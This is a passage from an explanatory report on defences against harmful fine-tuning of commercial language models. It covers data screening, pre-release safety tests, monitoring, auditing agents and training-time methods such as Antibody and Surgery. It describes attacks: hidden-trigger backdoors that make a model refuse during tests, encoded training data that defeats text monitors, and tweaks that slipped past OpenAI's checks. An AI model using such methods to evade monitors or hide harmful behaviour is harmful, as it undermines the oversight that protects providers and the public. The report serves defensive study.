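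The formula overstates the problem for most customers and understates it for a few, because a classifier's errors are not independent. Examples in the same file usually resemble each other, so a classifier that confuses gardening advice about poisons with advice on poisoning people will repeatedly flag a garden centre's examples but not a bank's. If 100 customers each submit 10,000 examples, with an average of one wrong flag per file, and the errors fall at random, the provider rejects about 63 jobs. If one customer has all 100 flags, the provider rejects only that customer's job, but does so every time the customer submits it.

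If a provider tolerates a few flags per file, random errors will rarely cause it to reject a harmless job. With *f* at 0.01% and 10,000 examples, a provider that rejects a file only after the sixth flag would reject about 0.06% of harmless jobs, compared with 63% under the one-flag rule. This would not help the garden centre much. It would also let attackers include a few harmful examples, which can be enough to change a model. A provider that tolerates flags therefore has to keep the limit low and rely on its later checks.

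### The rules at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI appears to have adopted some tolerance of this kind. The error message in *Fine-tuning blocked* attributes the rejection to "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", and the customer in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, another post on OpenAI's forum, received the same message. That wording does not fit the one-flag rule that Halawi and colleagues described in 2024. OpenAI may have changed the rule since, or the rule may always have been more complicated. The message also gives an alternative reason, that the file tries to create outputs that break the policies, which could mean that OpenAI judges the file as a whole as well as its individual examples.

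Like the first customer, the second had tested the data with OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged nothing. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* had set the cut-off at 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which should have made the tool extremely sensitive. If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI now screens training files with something other than, or in addition to, the public tool. This is good for security because an attacker could use an identical public tool to test a file before uploading it. But it also means honest customers cannot find out which of their examples caused the rejection.

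A third customer, in *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, tried to train a personal therapy assistant and complained that OpenAI offered no appeal and no practical way to trace the problem. ChatGPT had answered the same prompts when the customer entered them one at a time. This does not necessarily contradict the restriction, because ChatGPT's model has its refusal training intact, while training data on distress and self-harm could change how the new model handles those subjects. The customer's frustration is still understandable, because OpenAI's message did not explain any of this.

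OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning, the kind that the insurer used, describes safety tests of the finished model but not the screening of text files. For reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies questions and a grader (a program that scores the model's answers), OpenAI requires both the training file and the test file to pass an automated screen "for product safety reasons". The screen starts when the customer starts a job, rather than when they upload the file, and takes longer for large files. Once a file has passed, the customer can reuse it without delay.

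That last rule could matter after a vendor has fixed a flaw. If a pass never expires, a file that OpenAI accepted before it tightened its screening would remain usable, and only new uploads would go through the stricter check. OpenAI does not explain whether it screens old files again when its rules change. Screening the file is also less informative for reinforcement fine-tuning, because what the model learns depends on which answers the grader rewards. The questions could be harmless while the grader favours harmful answers, so a provider would have to examine the grader too.

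OpenAI is more lenient with images than with text. According to *Vision fine-tuning*, it scans images before training, leaves out any that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to tell humans from programs), and continues the job with the remaining data. Microsoft also skips images of people, faces and CAPTCHAs on Azure. These rules are cruder than a classifier for harmful content, since most photographs of people are harmless, but customers can predict their effect.

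Prediction still fails when the classifier wrongly detects people in an image. In *Issue with Too Many Image Skipping During Vision-Fine-Tuning*, a customer reports that OpenAI skipped 1,730 of 9,443 examples, or 18%, although nearly all the pictures were of plants. A false-positive rate can't be calculated from this because OpenAI gave several reasons for the skipped images, including broken links, invalid formats, people and children, and the customer did not report how many fell under each.

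Microsoft describes its text checks in more detail. In *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a 2025 guide for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it explains that it sets the thresholds and customers can't change them. Azure customers can apply for permission to loosen the content filters on a deployed model, but these custom settings don't affect the fine-tuning checks.

Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes how the checks affected a customer with a legitimate need for unpleasant data. (RAI stands for "responsible AI".) Her organisation had permission to modify the filters on its deployed models, but its job to train a classifier failed because Azure found 70 violent examples in the validation file, the data used to measure progress during training. She explained that the classifier needed these examples and asked whether the permission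 could extend to the fine-tuning checks. Under Microsoft's published rules, it could not. Azure's error message does, however, give the line numbers of sample offending examples, which is much more than the customers on OpenAI's forum received.

A customer who wants to strengthen a model's refusals could run into the same problem. Refusal training requires examples of harmful requests, and a screen that checks only the requests would flag them just as it flags an attack. Halawi and colleagues evidently expected OpenAI's screen to do this, because they took precautions to keep it from flagging the refusal examples in their own file. OpenAI tells customers whose models fail its safety tests to consider adding training data in the weak categories. If its screen does flag harmful requests regardless of the answer, OpenAI could reject the corrected files of customers who follow that advice.

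### The privacy objection

Qi and colleagues list risks to privacy and intellectual property among the drawbacks of screening. A hospital's training file may contain patient letters, and a law firm's may contain confidential advice to clients.

The privacy objection to screening is weaker for a fine-tuning service, because the provider must already hold the data to train on it. An automated check adds one more program that processes the text on the provider's machines. The additional risk comes from what the provider does afterwards, such as keeping another copy, letting employees read flagged examples, or using the data to improve its own products.

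Microsoft's and OpenAI's promises mainly address those risks. Microsoft runs its evaluations in private workspaces dedicated to the customer, in the same region as the customer's service. It does not store training data for the evaluation and keeps only the verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model. OpenAI's *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* promises customers full ownership of their business data and rules out training OpenAI's own models on it without their explicit permission. Customers who agree to share their fine-tuning and evaluation data with OpenAI can qualify for lower prices when they use the finished model.

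These promises matter most to customers who would never be wrongly flagged. A customer who is wrongly flagged may want less privacy, because someone has to read the disputed examples to correct the mistake. A provider that keeps only the verdict has little evidence for settling an appeal or discovering that its classifier repeatedly misjudges therapists. It could offer human review to customers who ask for it and agree to share their data. That would have given the customer with the therapy assistant a way to contest the decision, and the provider would have learned its classifier's error rate on disputed files.

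## Testing the fine-tuned model and monitoring its use

Harmless-looking data can weaken a model's refusals, so the provider also needs to check the trained model. Before release, the provider sends the model a set of harmful requests, has a judge score the answers, and blocks the model if too many are harmful. If the model passes, the provider can still monitor its use.

### How OpenAI and Microsoft run the test

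OpenAI has probably run its pre-release test since July 2024. Of the test's 13 categories, four cover hatred, threats and violence, two cover self-harm, and two cover sexual content. The other five are instructions for illicit acts, propaganda, advice that breaks OpenAI's policies, and two levels of sensitive data. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own tests, since its categories may not cover what a particular product needs.

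Microsoft's 2025 guide for Azure describes a test that simulates a conversation with the fine-tuned model, using the same approach as for Microsoft's base models. The test covers only the same four kinds of harm as Microsoft's data screening. If the model produces harmful content above an acceptable rate, the customer cannot deploy it and does not pay for the training. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note*, the company's general testing tool uses one GPT-4o model as an attacker and a second to label the risk in each answer from "very low" to "high". The fine-tuning test uses Azure's built-in safety metrics, so it probably works in a similar way.

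Neither company says how many requests it sends or how often its judge is wrong. Outsiders can learn about the tests only by submitting jobs and seeing which ones fail.

### Whether the test gives the same verdict twice

In 2024, Bowen and colleagues at FAR AI submitted 30 fine-tuning jobs for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They trained some models on harmless passages from books, some on similar text with a small share of harmful or biased material, and others on program code.

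| Training data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Book text only (two jobs per model) | Both blocked after training | One blocked after training, one passed |
| Book text with a small share of harmful answers (four jobs per model) | All blocked after training | All blocked after training |
| Book text with a small share of biased political commentary (four jobs per model) | Three blocked after training, one rejected by data screening | All passed |
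| Program code, with some insecure code in four of the five jobs per model | All passed | All passed |

The GPT-4o mini results are weak evidence that the test recognises harm, because OpenAI also blocked that model when it was trained on harmless book text. The GPT-4o results are more informative. There, OpenAI blocked all four models that had learned from harmful answers, and Bowen and colleagues considered the test quite effective against this kind of data.

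The team could not explain why OpenAI blocked a GPT-4o model trained on book text alone but passed the models that had also learned from biased commentary. Those models were strongly biased against one politician, scoring close to the maximum on the team's bias measure. OpenAI's test may not have counted this bias, because its propaganda category covers ideology that violates OpenAI's policies, and hostile commentary on a politician may not violate them. If so, the commentary made no difference to the test, and OpenAI in effect ran the same harmless job six times and blocked it once. This could happen if training on book text weakens refusals just enough to bring the model close to the threshold for blocking.

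Chance strongly affects whether a model passes a safety test when its rate of fulfilling harmful requests is near the limit. Suppose a provider sends 100 harmful requests in each category and blocks a model that fulfils more than five of them. A model that tends to fulfil 3% of such requests passes a category about 92% of the time, and one that tends to fulfil 5% passes about 62% of the time. A model with a 3% rate in each of 13 categories passes all of them only about a third of the time. With 1,000 requests per category and the same 5% limit, it would almost always pass. A provider can make its verdicts more consistent by sending more requests, at a higher cost per job. Otherwise, a rejected file may pass when a customer or an attacker resubmits it.

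*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines whether a model's safety score stays the same when only the random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training) or the number of passes through the data changes. As its title indicates, fine-tuning makes safety results less consistent. The paper argues that researchers need to understand this variation before they can judge whether any mitigation works. A single job that passed before a vendor's fix and failed afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the fix worked.

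The vendor can also change the test. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that a GPT-4.1 mini model failed the safety test although an earlier model had passed with the same data, seed and settings. The data were questions about data analysis and plans for answering them. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem, and that customers might need to wait a day or two before retrying a rejected job. This suggests a fault on OpenAI's side rather than chance. If someone reruns a reported attack and it fails, the cause could be a fix, a fault of this kind or chance.

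### Models that refuse during the test

An attacker can deliberately hide a model's harmful behaviour from a safety test. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they met a hidden condition. In the ordinary test, the model's harmfulness rate was 4.2%, against 1.8% for the original model. When the requests met the condition, the rate was 63.3%. Training on the same harmful examples without the hidden condition had produced a rate of 91.8%, so hiding the behaviour reduced the rate by about a third.

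A stricter threshold would not solve this. The original GPT-3.5 Turbo scored up to 5.5% with some system prompts, so a threshold low enough to catch the disguised model could also reject the unmodified one. It would be even more likely to reject honest customers' models, because training on harmless data can raise the score much further.

No threshold could have caught the model that Halawi and colleagues trained, because it refused every harmful request in plain English and so looked slightly safer than the original GPT-4. A version trained without one of the team's precautions against detection fulfilled 7.7% of those requests, which the team thought might be enough for the provider to reject it.

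The test therefore raises the skill an attacker needs, though not always by much. Bowen and colleagues got a GPT-4o model past both of OpenAI's checks by slightly changing their harmful examples. The model then refused only 4% of harmful test requests, down from 94% before training. One team member thought of the change in a morning and carried it out in an afternoon.

A fine-tuned model can also behave differently in testing and in use without an attacker. FAR AI's earlier GPT-4 model, trained only on harmless data, fulfilled few harmful requests when they were worded plainly but most of them when the wording invited an answer. A provider could add that wording to its test, but it cannot add every condition a customer might invent, because the possibilities are unlimited.

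### Reading what customers send and receive

A provider that monitors use does not have to guess the condition, because an attacker who wants harmful answers has to send requests that meet it, and the provider can read both the requests and the answers. On Azure, Microsoft's *Default safety policies* apply to both requests and answers. If either exceeds the severity threshold for a category, Azure blocks the call and returns an error that names the category. The default categories include the four kinds of harmful content in the pre-release test, as well as attempts to hijack a model through text in its input. Customers can configure the policies, so the protection depends partly on the same customer whose model might be harmful.

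Monitoring would probably have worked against Qi and colleagues' disguised model, because its harmful answers were in ordinary English and a classifier can detect such answers whatever caused the model to give them. Halawi and colleagues similarly argue that classifiers applied to the fine-tuned model's conversations would still detect the harm from another of Qi and colleagues' attacks, which used ten training examples with no explicitly toxic content.

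Encoding defeats this kind of monitoring. GPT-4 flagged only 4.2% of the encoded answers from Halawi and colleagues' model, while the model itself flagged 99.2%. But letting a fine-tuned model monitor its own conversations has the same weakness as letting it screen its own training file. Halawi and colleagues describe this as "extracting trusted useful work from a potentially compromised system".

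A monitor doesn't need the same training as the model it watches, as long as it can read the text. Halawi and colleagues also tried simpler encodings, published in 2023, that work through prompts alone, and a GPT-4 classifier reliably detected the harmful conversations. Fine-tuning helps attackers because it can teach a model an encoding that the monitor cannot read. A provider can narrow that gap by monitoring an older model with a much stronger one. OpenAI could do this for its fine-tuning service, which offers the older GPT-4.1 family.

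A provider could also monitor the model's internal activity instead of its text. Halawi and colleagues reason that a model discussing bombs or drugs must represent those subjects internally, whatever encoding it writes in. A provider could train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise that activity. The team could not test this because OpenAI does not release GPT-4's weights, but OpenAI could.

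### Auditing agents

The pre-release test misses hidden conditions because the provider asks the same questions whatever the customer trained the model on. The training file usually contains clues to the condition, because the model learned it from that file. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, October 2025) proposed having a language model read the file before deciding what to ask.

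Their auditor is an agent, meaning a language model that can use software tools over many steps. It receives the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned model. It can read individual examples, have smaller models summarize the whole file, send the same request to both the original and fine-tuned models, and write and run code. It can also run Qi and colleagues' standard test of 330 harmful requests, either unchanged or adapted to whatever attack it suspects. Comparing the two models helps it distinguish what the customer's training changed from what the original model already did.

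In one audit, the agent read three examples from a file that Egler and colleagues had built with the covert malicious fine-tuning method. It worked out the encoding and sent an encoded harmful request to the original and fine-tuned models. The original model replied that the message seemed to be scrambled. The fine-tuned model gave an encoded harmful answer, which the agent decoded. In 2024, GPT-4 had failed to work out the same encoding even from 25 examples. The agent was a stronger auditor, but the encoding was a year old, so this result does not show that the agent could work out a new one.

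At the end of an audit, the agent gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10 and explains its reasons. A score of 0 to 2 means the model behaved safely throughout, 5 or 6 means it gave some concerning answers in particular situations, and 9 or 10 means it failed severely and systematically. The provider chooses a cut-off and treats any job at or above it as hostile. A lower cut-off catches more attacks but also wrongly flags more honest customers.

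Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs. They had trained all thirteen through OpenAI's service, and all had passed its existing checks. Two attacks used encodings from Halawi and colleagues, one came from Qi and colleagues, and one came from Kazdan and colleagues. Another hid a few harmful examples in an otherwise harmless file. Two used insecure code, which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, and in one of these the harm appeared only under a hidden condition. The eighth trained a model on number sequences that a harmful model had produced.

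The harmless jobs were also difficult cases. They included Alpaca and another general collection of questions and answers, data linking proteins to diseases, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the attack files, but it flagged about 11% of the examples in the second general collection, including a passage reflecting on death.

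The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of hostile jobs and 100 of harmless ones per set. The table shows how often it detected the hostile jobs at three false-positive rates.

| What the agent could do | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
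| Read the file and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| As above, and adapt the test to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| As above, with summaries of the whole file | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| As above, and write and run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The first row is closest to the tests that OpenAI and Microsoft describe. The agent with every tool detected almost three times as many attacks at the same false-positive rate. Most of the gain came from combining the file with a test adapted to it, since reading the file alone and running the standard test alone each detected less than a quarter of the attacks.

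The column for 1% false positives is less reliable than it looks, because a 1% rate over 100 harmless audits means the agent wrongly flagged only one. One error in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 0.1% to about 5%, and the uncertainty is even greater because the 100 audits cover only five jobs. This uncertainty probably also explains the odd fifth row, where extra information seems to make the agent much worse. The last two rows are nearly equal at 5% false positives, so the drop to 4.2% in the 1% column may come from a few harmless audits that happened to get very high scores.

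With all its tools and a cut-off of 9, the agent caught every attack in at least some audits. It had the most trouble with the number sequences, because nothing in them looks harmful. When it did catch that attack, it was often because the wording of the prompts made it suspect a jailbreak. Summaries of the whole file helped it find the few harmful examples hidden among harmless ones, which it could easily miss by reading a sample.

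Some of the false alarms were reasonable. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent, and the teaching code could help someone looking for exploits. In other cases the agent misread the purpose of the data, such as when it treated the protein data as false medical information. Egler and colleagues admit that a sufficiently strong auditor can jailbreak a harmless model. A provider that lets the auditor search without a time limit would therefore eventually find something wrong with almost every customer's model.

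A second design reduced the false alarms. Ten agents audited the same job separately, and an eleventh read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. With access only to the training file and both models, this group detected 49.4% of attacks without flagging any harmless jobs, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same access. Using several agents helps because a single agent sometimes focuses too much on a few examples.

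A single audit with that basic access cost about $1 and took several minutes. Egler and colleagues compare this with the average cost of their fine-tuning jobs, $120, which is far higher. But Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than $0.20. Auditing that job once would cost a provider at least five times as much as the job itself, and using the group of eleven would cost more than 50 times as much. Providers could cover this with a minimum charge per job, which would hardly affect large customers but would discourage small experiments.

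Detection also depends on which model does the auditing. Egler and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 because the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 made it refuse to engage with some of the dangerous or encoded material. With basic access, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks at 1% false positives, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet 4, while the open model Qwen 2.5 was worse at drawing out harmful behaviour. Stronger models released since then may detect more. A provider will have to exempt its auditor from some safeguards to use its best models for this work.

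An attacker who knows that an agent will read the file can include text meant to mislead it, such as a claim that the data is harmless. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their agent and failed, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed. They also say that attackers can still often evade the agent and that it needs more work before a provider could deploy it. If each attempt has a 56% chance of being caught, an attacker with three independent attempts has about an 82% chance of getting at least one through, unless the provider closes the account after the first detection. Egler and colleagues expect the agent to do better with access to the model's internals, including probes like those Halawi and colleagues suggested. Jack Youstra has since used such probes against encoded attacks.

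### When few customers are hostile

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but its effect depends on how many customers are hostile. Nobody has published that figure for a fine-tuning service. Suppose it is 1 job in 1,000, and that an auditor detects half of the hostile jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, roughly what Egler and colleagues measured. Out of 100,000 jobs, 100 are hostile and the auditor flags 50 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless jobs. Of the 1,049 flagged jobs, about 5% are hostile:

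$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.5}{0.001 \times 0.5 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 4.8\%$$

The result changes with the assumptions. The first row of this table is the example above.

| Hostile jobs | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share of flagged jobs that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% | 33% |
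| 1 in 100 | 50% | 1% | 34% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |

Even if an auditor caught every attack, ten out of every eleven jobs it flagged would be false alarms. Cutting false positives by 90% helps much more than catching every attack. The group of eleven agents, which raises fewer false alarms, may therefore be more useful to a provider than a single agent that detects slightly more attacks.

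With the figures in the first row, a provider that automatically blocked every flagged job would turn away about 20 honest customers for each attacker it stopped. If people reviewed the flagged jobs instead, at an hour each, the 1,049 reviews would take one person about half a year, a modest amount of work for 100,000 jobs. The reviewers would have to read customers' files and the models' answers, and for an encoded attack they would need the agent's explanation to understand either.

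A second automated audit of the flagged jobs would be cheaper. If its errors were independent of the first audit's, it would flag 25 of the 50 hostile jobs again and only about 10 of the 999 harmless ones, so most of the remaining jobs would be hostile. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because whatever led the first auditor to flag a Kashmiri model would probably lead the second to flag it too. The second audit would also clear half of the hostile jobs the first one caught.

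Some of the 999 jobs would also deserve attention, because ordinary data can weaken refusals even when the customer means no harm. Egler and colleagues accept that a provider may need to stop such jobs. When a job is flagged, the provider could warn the customer and offer to repair the model, closing the account only if a reviewer finds evidence of harmful intent.

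## Changing the training so that refusals survive

Because the provider runs the training, it can also try to keep the customer's data from weakening the model's refusals. This would protect careless customers without requiring the provider to reject their files or decide whether a customer is hostile.

### Mixing in refusal examples

The simplest method is to mix refusal examples into the customer's training file, so that the model is also trained to refuse. Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, using refusal examples that another team had published.

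| Customer's data | Harmfulness rate before training | After training on the customer's data alone | After training with refusal examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 72.1% with 10 added, 26.4% with 50, 23.0% with 100 |
| Ten examples with no explicitly toxic content | 0% | 87.3% | 43.3% with 3 added, 40.0% with 5, 13.0% with 10 |
| Alpaca, one pass | 5.5% | 31.8% | 21.8% with 250 added, 19.7% with 500, 22.1% with 1,000 |

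Refusal examples helped every time but never fully restored the model's original safety. With 100 harmful and 100 refusal examples, the model still fulfilled about 76 of the 330 test requests, compared with about six before training. With the Alpaca dataset, 1,000 refusal examples worked no better than 250. Qi and colleagues had expected their fix to fall short of the original safety training, because OpenAI had used human ratings to teach the model to refuse, while their method only had it imitate sample refusals. They did not measure how the added examples affected the customer's own task.

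Mixing in refusal examples is even weaker against covert malicious fine-tuning. Halawi and colleagues found that a model can learn to refuse plain requests and fulfil encoded ones, because it can tell the two apart. Refusal examples in plain English only strengthen refusals that the attacker doesn't need to remove. The provider would have to add refusals of encoded requests, which it cannot write until it has worked out the encoding.

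### Limiting, hardening and repairing

A provider can also limit how far training moves the weights, on the reasoning that a model close to the original will still refuse. A crude way is to make each training step smaller. In one test on Llama 3, cutting the steps to a tenth of their usual size lowered the harmfulness rate from 27.6% to 14.8%, but it also lowered the share of the customer's maths problems that the model solved from 64.7% to 47.7%. Because the customer is paying for better performance on the task, the provider needs a limit that preserves refusals with less loss of that performance.

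Lisa, a method from 2024, alternates between training on the customer's data and on refusal examples, and penalises large changes to the weights since the last switch. ConstrainedSFT restricts how much training can change the first few words of an answer, because refusal training mostly affects those words. In the same test on Llama 3, Lisa reduced the harmfulness rate to 14.8% and ConstrainedSFT to 17.6%, and both models did slightly better at maths than the undefended model.

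In hardening, the provider changes the refusal training before any customer uploads a file, so that later fine-tuning weakens refusals less. The provider does this work once per base model rather than once per job, but as *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out, it can't see the customer's data or know what share of it is harmful.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well hardening holds up by running nine attacks on 21 open models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened. For each attack on each model, the team tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than 10%. Every model, including the hardened ones, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model complies with harmful requests.

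This is a harsher test than a fine-tuning service has to pass, because the attacker holds the weights and chooses all the settings. It still casts doubt on the results that developers of these defences report. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that papers on these defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while independent testers have confirmed only several hundred.

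*GradShield* (2026) describes three ways to repair a model after training: projecting, merging or masking its weights. In projection, the provider keeps only the part of the customer's change that lies in directions it considers safe. In merging, it combines the fine-tuned weights with those of a model that still refuses. In masking, it switches off the weights it links to harmful answers. Repair does not require reading the training file, which could help against encoded data. Halawi and colleagues mention a related idea that they did not test, in which the provider trains the model so that harmful changes collect in one part of the weights, then removes that part before use.

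### Antibody: making harmful examples count for less

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, combine hardening with a change to the customer's training run. The hardening relies on the harmful loss, which measures how improbable the model finds harmful answers. A model that refuses has a high harmful loss, and an attacker's examples push the weights in whatever direction lowers it. If the loss hardly falls in any direction nearby, each harmful example gives only a weak push. The provider measures this as sharpness:

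$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi-\theta\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

Here θ is the current weights, φ is any set of weights within a small distance ρ of θ, and the second term is the lowest harmful loss in that neighbourhood. If the harmful loss is 5.0 now and a small step can bring it down to 4.2, the sharpness is 0.8. During refusal training, the provider lowers the sharpness while keeping the harmful loss high. It adds the sharpness term only when an ordinary step of refusal training doesn't reduce the sharpness enough.

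Small pushes can still add up, so the provider also weights the customer's examples during fine-tuning. For each request *x* with the wanted answer *y*, it compares how probable the model finds that answer with how probable it finds a stock refusal *y*ᵣ:

$$r = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y_r \mid x)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The symbol π stands for the model's probability, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Suppose a batch contains three of the insurer's letters, each with a score *r* of 2, and one harmful example with a score of −2. With τ at 1, the value used in the paper, each letter gets a weight of about 33% and the harmful example about 0.6%, compared with 25% each in ordinary training. The provider recalculates the weights at every step because the model changes during training.

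This works only while the model still tends to refuse harmful requests. During the hardening stage, the provider therefore simulates an attack by moving the weights one step towards harmful answers, then trains the model to refuse from there.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with seven to nine billion weights each. In the main test, the customer's file had 1,000 examples, of which 80% were school maths problems and 20% were harmful requests with compliant answers. For Llama 2, ordinary training gave a harmfulness rate of 23.9%. Hardening for low sharpness reduced it to 13.0%, weighting the examples to 4.4%, and the rehearsal to 1.2%. A provider that controls the training run can therefore do much better than one that only hardens the model in advance.

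When the team varied the harmful share of the training file from 5% to 25%, the rate stayed between 0.95% and 1.3%, while under ordinary training it rose from 10.7% to 27.9%. With no harmful examples in the file, the rate was 0.95%, compared with 2.05% after ordinary training. The model also solved more maths problems than it did after ordinary training, so an honest customer would have lost nothing on this task.

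The result was much weaker on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions like those many assistants handle. Antibody reduced the harmfulness rate only from 39.5% to 24.2%, while Lisa, the older method, reduced it to 11.4%. With Antibody, GPT-4 judged the model's answers better than reference answers 58.1% of the time, down from 61.4%. General instructions look more like harmful requests than maths problems do, which may make the weights less effective at separating the two. The team also trained for 100 passes on this data instead of 20, and ran the test only once.

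### Surgery: a penalty on attention

*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) changes only the customer's training run and leaves the base model as it is. The method concerns attention heads, the components that determine how much a model draws on each earlier word when it processes the next one. Many heads direct most of their attention to a single position, usually the first, regardless of the text. Researchers call this position an attention sink.

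At each training step, the provider takes a batch of the customer's examples and two batches of its own. One of its batches pairs harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other pairs harmful requests with refusals. For each head *h*, it computes the average attention that goes to the sink, α, and subtracts the figure for refusals from the figure for harmful answers:

$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusal})$$

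If a head sends 60% of its attention to the sink on harmful answers and 50% on refusals, its divergence *d* is 0.1. The provider adds a penalty for every head with a positive divergence to the customer's training loss *f*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; f(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max(0, d_h)$$

*H* is the number of heads, and λ, which the team set at 300, sets the weight of the penalty relative to the customer's task. A head with a negative divergence adds nothing to the penalty. After training with the penalty, the divergences of more than 96% of heads had shifted towards negative values.

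The explanation for why this should make a model safer is less convincing than the results. Liu and colleagues found more heads with positive divergence as they trained on more harmful data, in one case 580 instead of 553. They also switched heads off to test whether the positive ones cause harmful answers, but they describe the outcome in two opposite ways. An alternative penalty, based on the strength of each head's internal activity, classed about half of the heads differently but reduced Llama 3's harmfulness rate to 9.4%, close to the 8.9% for attention sinks. The benefit may come from penalising any stronger response to harmful answers than to refusals, rather than from anything special about sinks.

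This table compares each method with ordinary fine-tuning on maths problems. The two teams used different test questions, training settings and shares of harmful training data (20% for Antibody, 10% for Surgery), so the table can't show which method is better.

| Method | Model | Harmfulness rate, ordinary training | With the method | Maths problems solved, ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
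| Antibody | Llama 2 7B | 23.9% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| Antibody | Qwen 2 7B | 14.5% | 0.6% | 64.7% | 67.3% |
| Antibody | Gemma 2 9B | 32.1% | 0.9% | 56.7% | 57.4% |
| Surgery | Llama 3 8B | 27.6% | 8.9% | 64.7% | 68.5% |
| Surgery | Gemma 2 9B | 27.3% | 8.2% | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| Surgery | Qwen 2.5 14B | 27.3% | 11.3% | 90.7% | 89.7% |

Surgery also worked on harmful test requests from other collections. The rate for Llama 3 fell from 28.8% to 9.5% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and from 30.9% to 13.0% on SORRY-Bench. With harmful shares from 5% to 20%, the rate stayed between 8.8% and 9.6%.

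### How far the results carry over

All of these models are small by commercial standards, and results do not carry over reliably even between small models. Both teams compared their method with Lisa on Gemma 2 9B, but they prepared and trained the model differently. Lisa reduced the harmfulness rate from 32.1% to 13.0% in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, but raised it from 27.3% to 32.2% in those by Liu and colleagues. Li and colleagues also found that a defence's effect depended on the model's architecture and earlier refusal training. A vendor would have to run its own tests on each model it sells.

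Both methods also work less well when each training step is large. At ten times their usual step sizes, the harmfulness rate rose considerably with Antibody and was 23.3% with Surgery, although the Surgery model could then solve only 6.2% of the maths problems. This matters less for a fine-tuning service than for open weights, because the provider can cap the step size.

A more serious gap is that the main experiments use an attacker who mixes openly harmful examples into ordinary data and does not adjust to the defence. Nguyen and colleagues also tested harmful examples from a different source, the 100 that Qi and colleagues had used. These scored clearly below the harmless examples, but the team gives no harmfulness rate for this test. Encoded data would be much harder to defend against, because Antibody lowers an example's weight when the model favours refusing it, and a model is not especially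 likely to refuse a request it cannot decode. Surgery applies its penalty to the provider's own plain-text examples, so it may not affect how the model responds to encoded ones. Neither method is therefore likely to stop covert malicious fine-tuning.

Antibody's weighting could also work badly for some honest customers, such as the Azure customer that needed violent examples to train a classifier. If the model tends to refuse such material, the provider would give these examples little weight, and the customer would get a poor classifier with no error message. Both teams measured harmful answers and performance on the customer's task, but not how often the model wrongly refused harmless requests.

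Li and colleagues found in experiments that a defence at one stage rarely works against attacks at another, so providers have reason to combine these methods with screening and monitoring. They also still need to test models before release. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that there is still no reliable way to certify that a model keeps its refusals after fine-tuning, and recommends running the same set of safety tests after every update.

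### Whether vendors use these methods

There is no public evidence that any vendor changes its fine-tuning process to preserve refusals. OpenAI and Microsoft describe screening data, testing finished models and filtering requests, but their guides do not mention adding refusal examples or changing the training objective. Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that commercial services could add mandatory refusal examples to every job, and OpenAI has not said whether it took up the idea. A vendor could do so without telling anyone, since customers never see the training run. If OpenAI was using such a method by early 2025, it was not enough to stop the attack by Kazdan and colleagues on GPT-4o.

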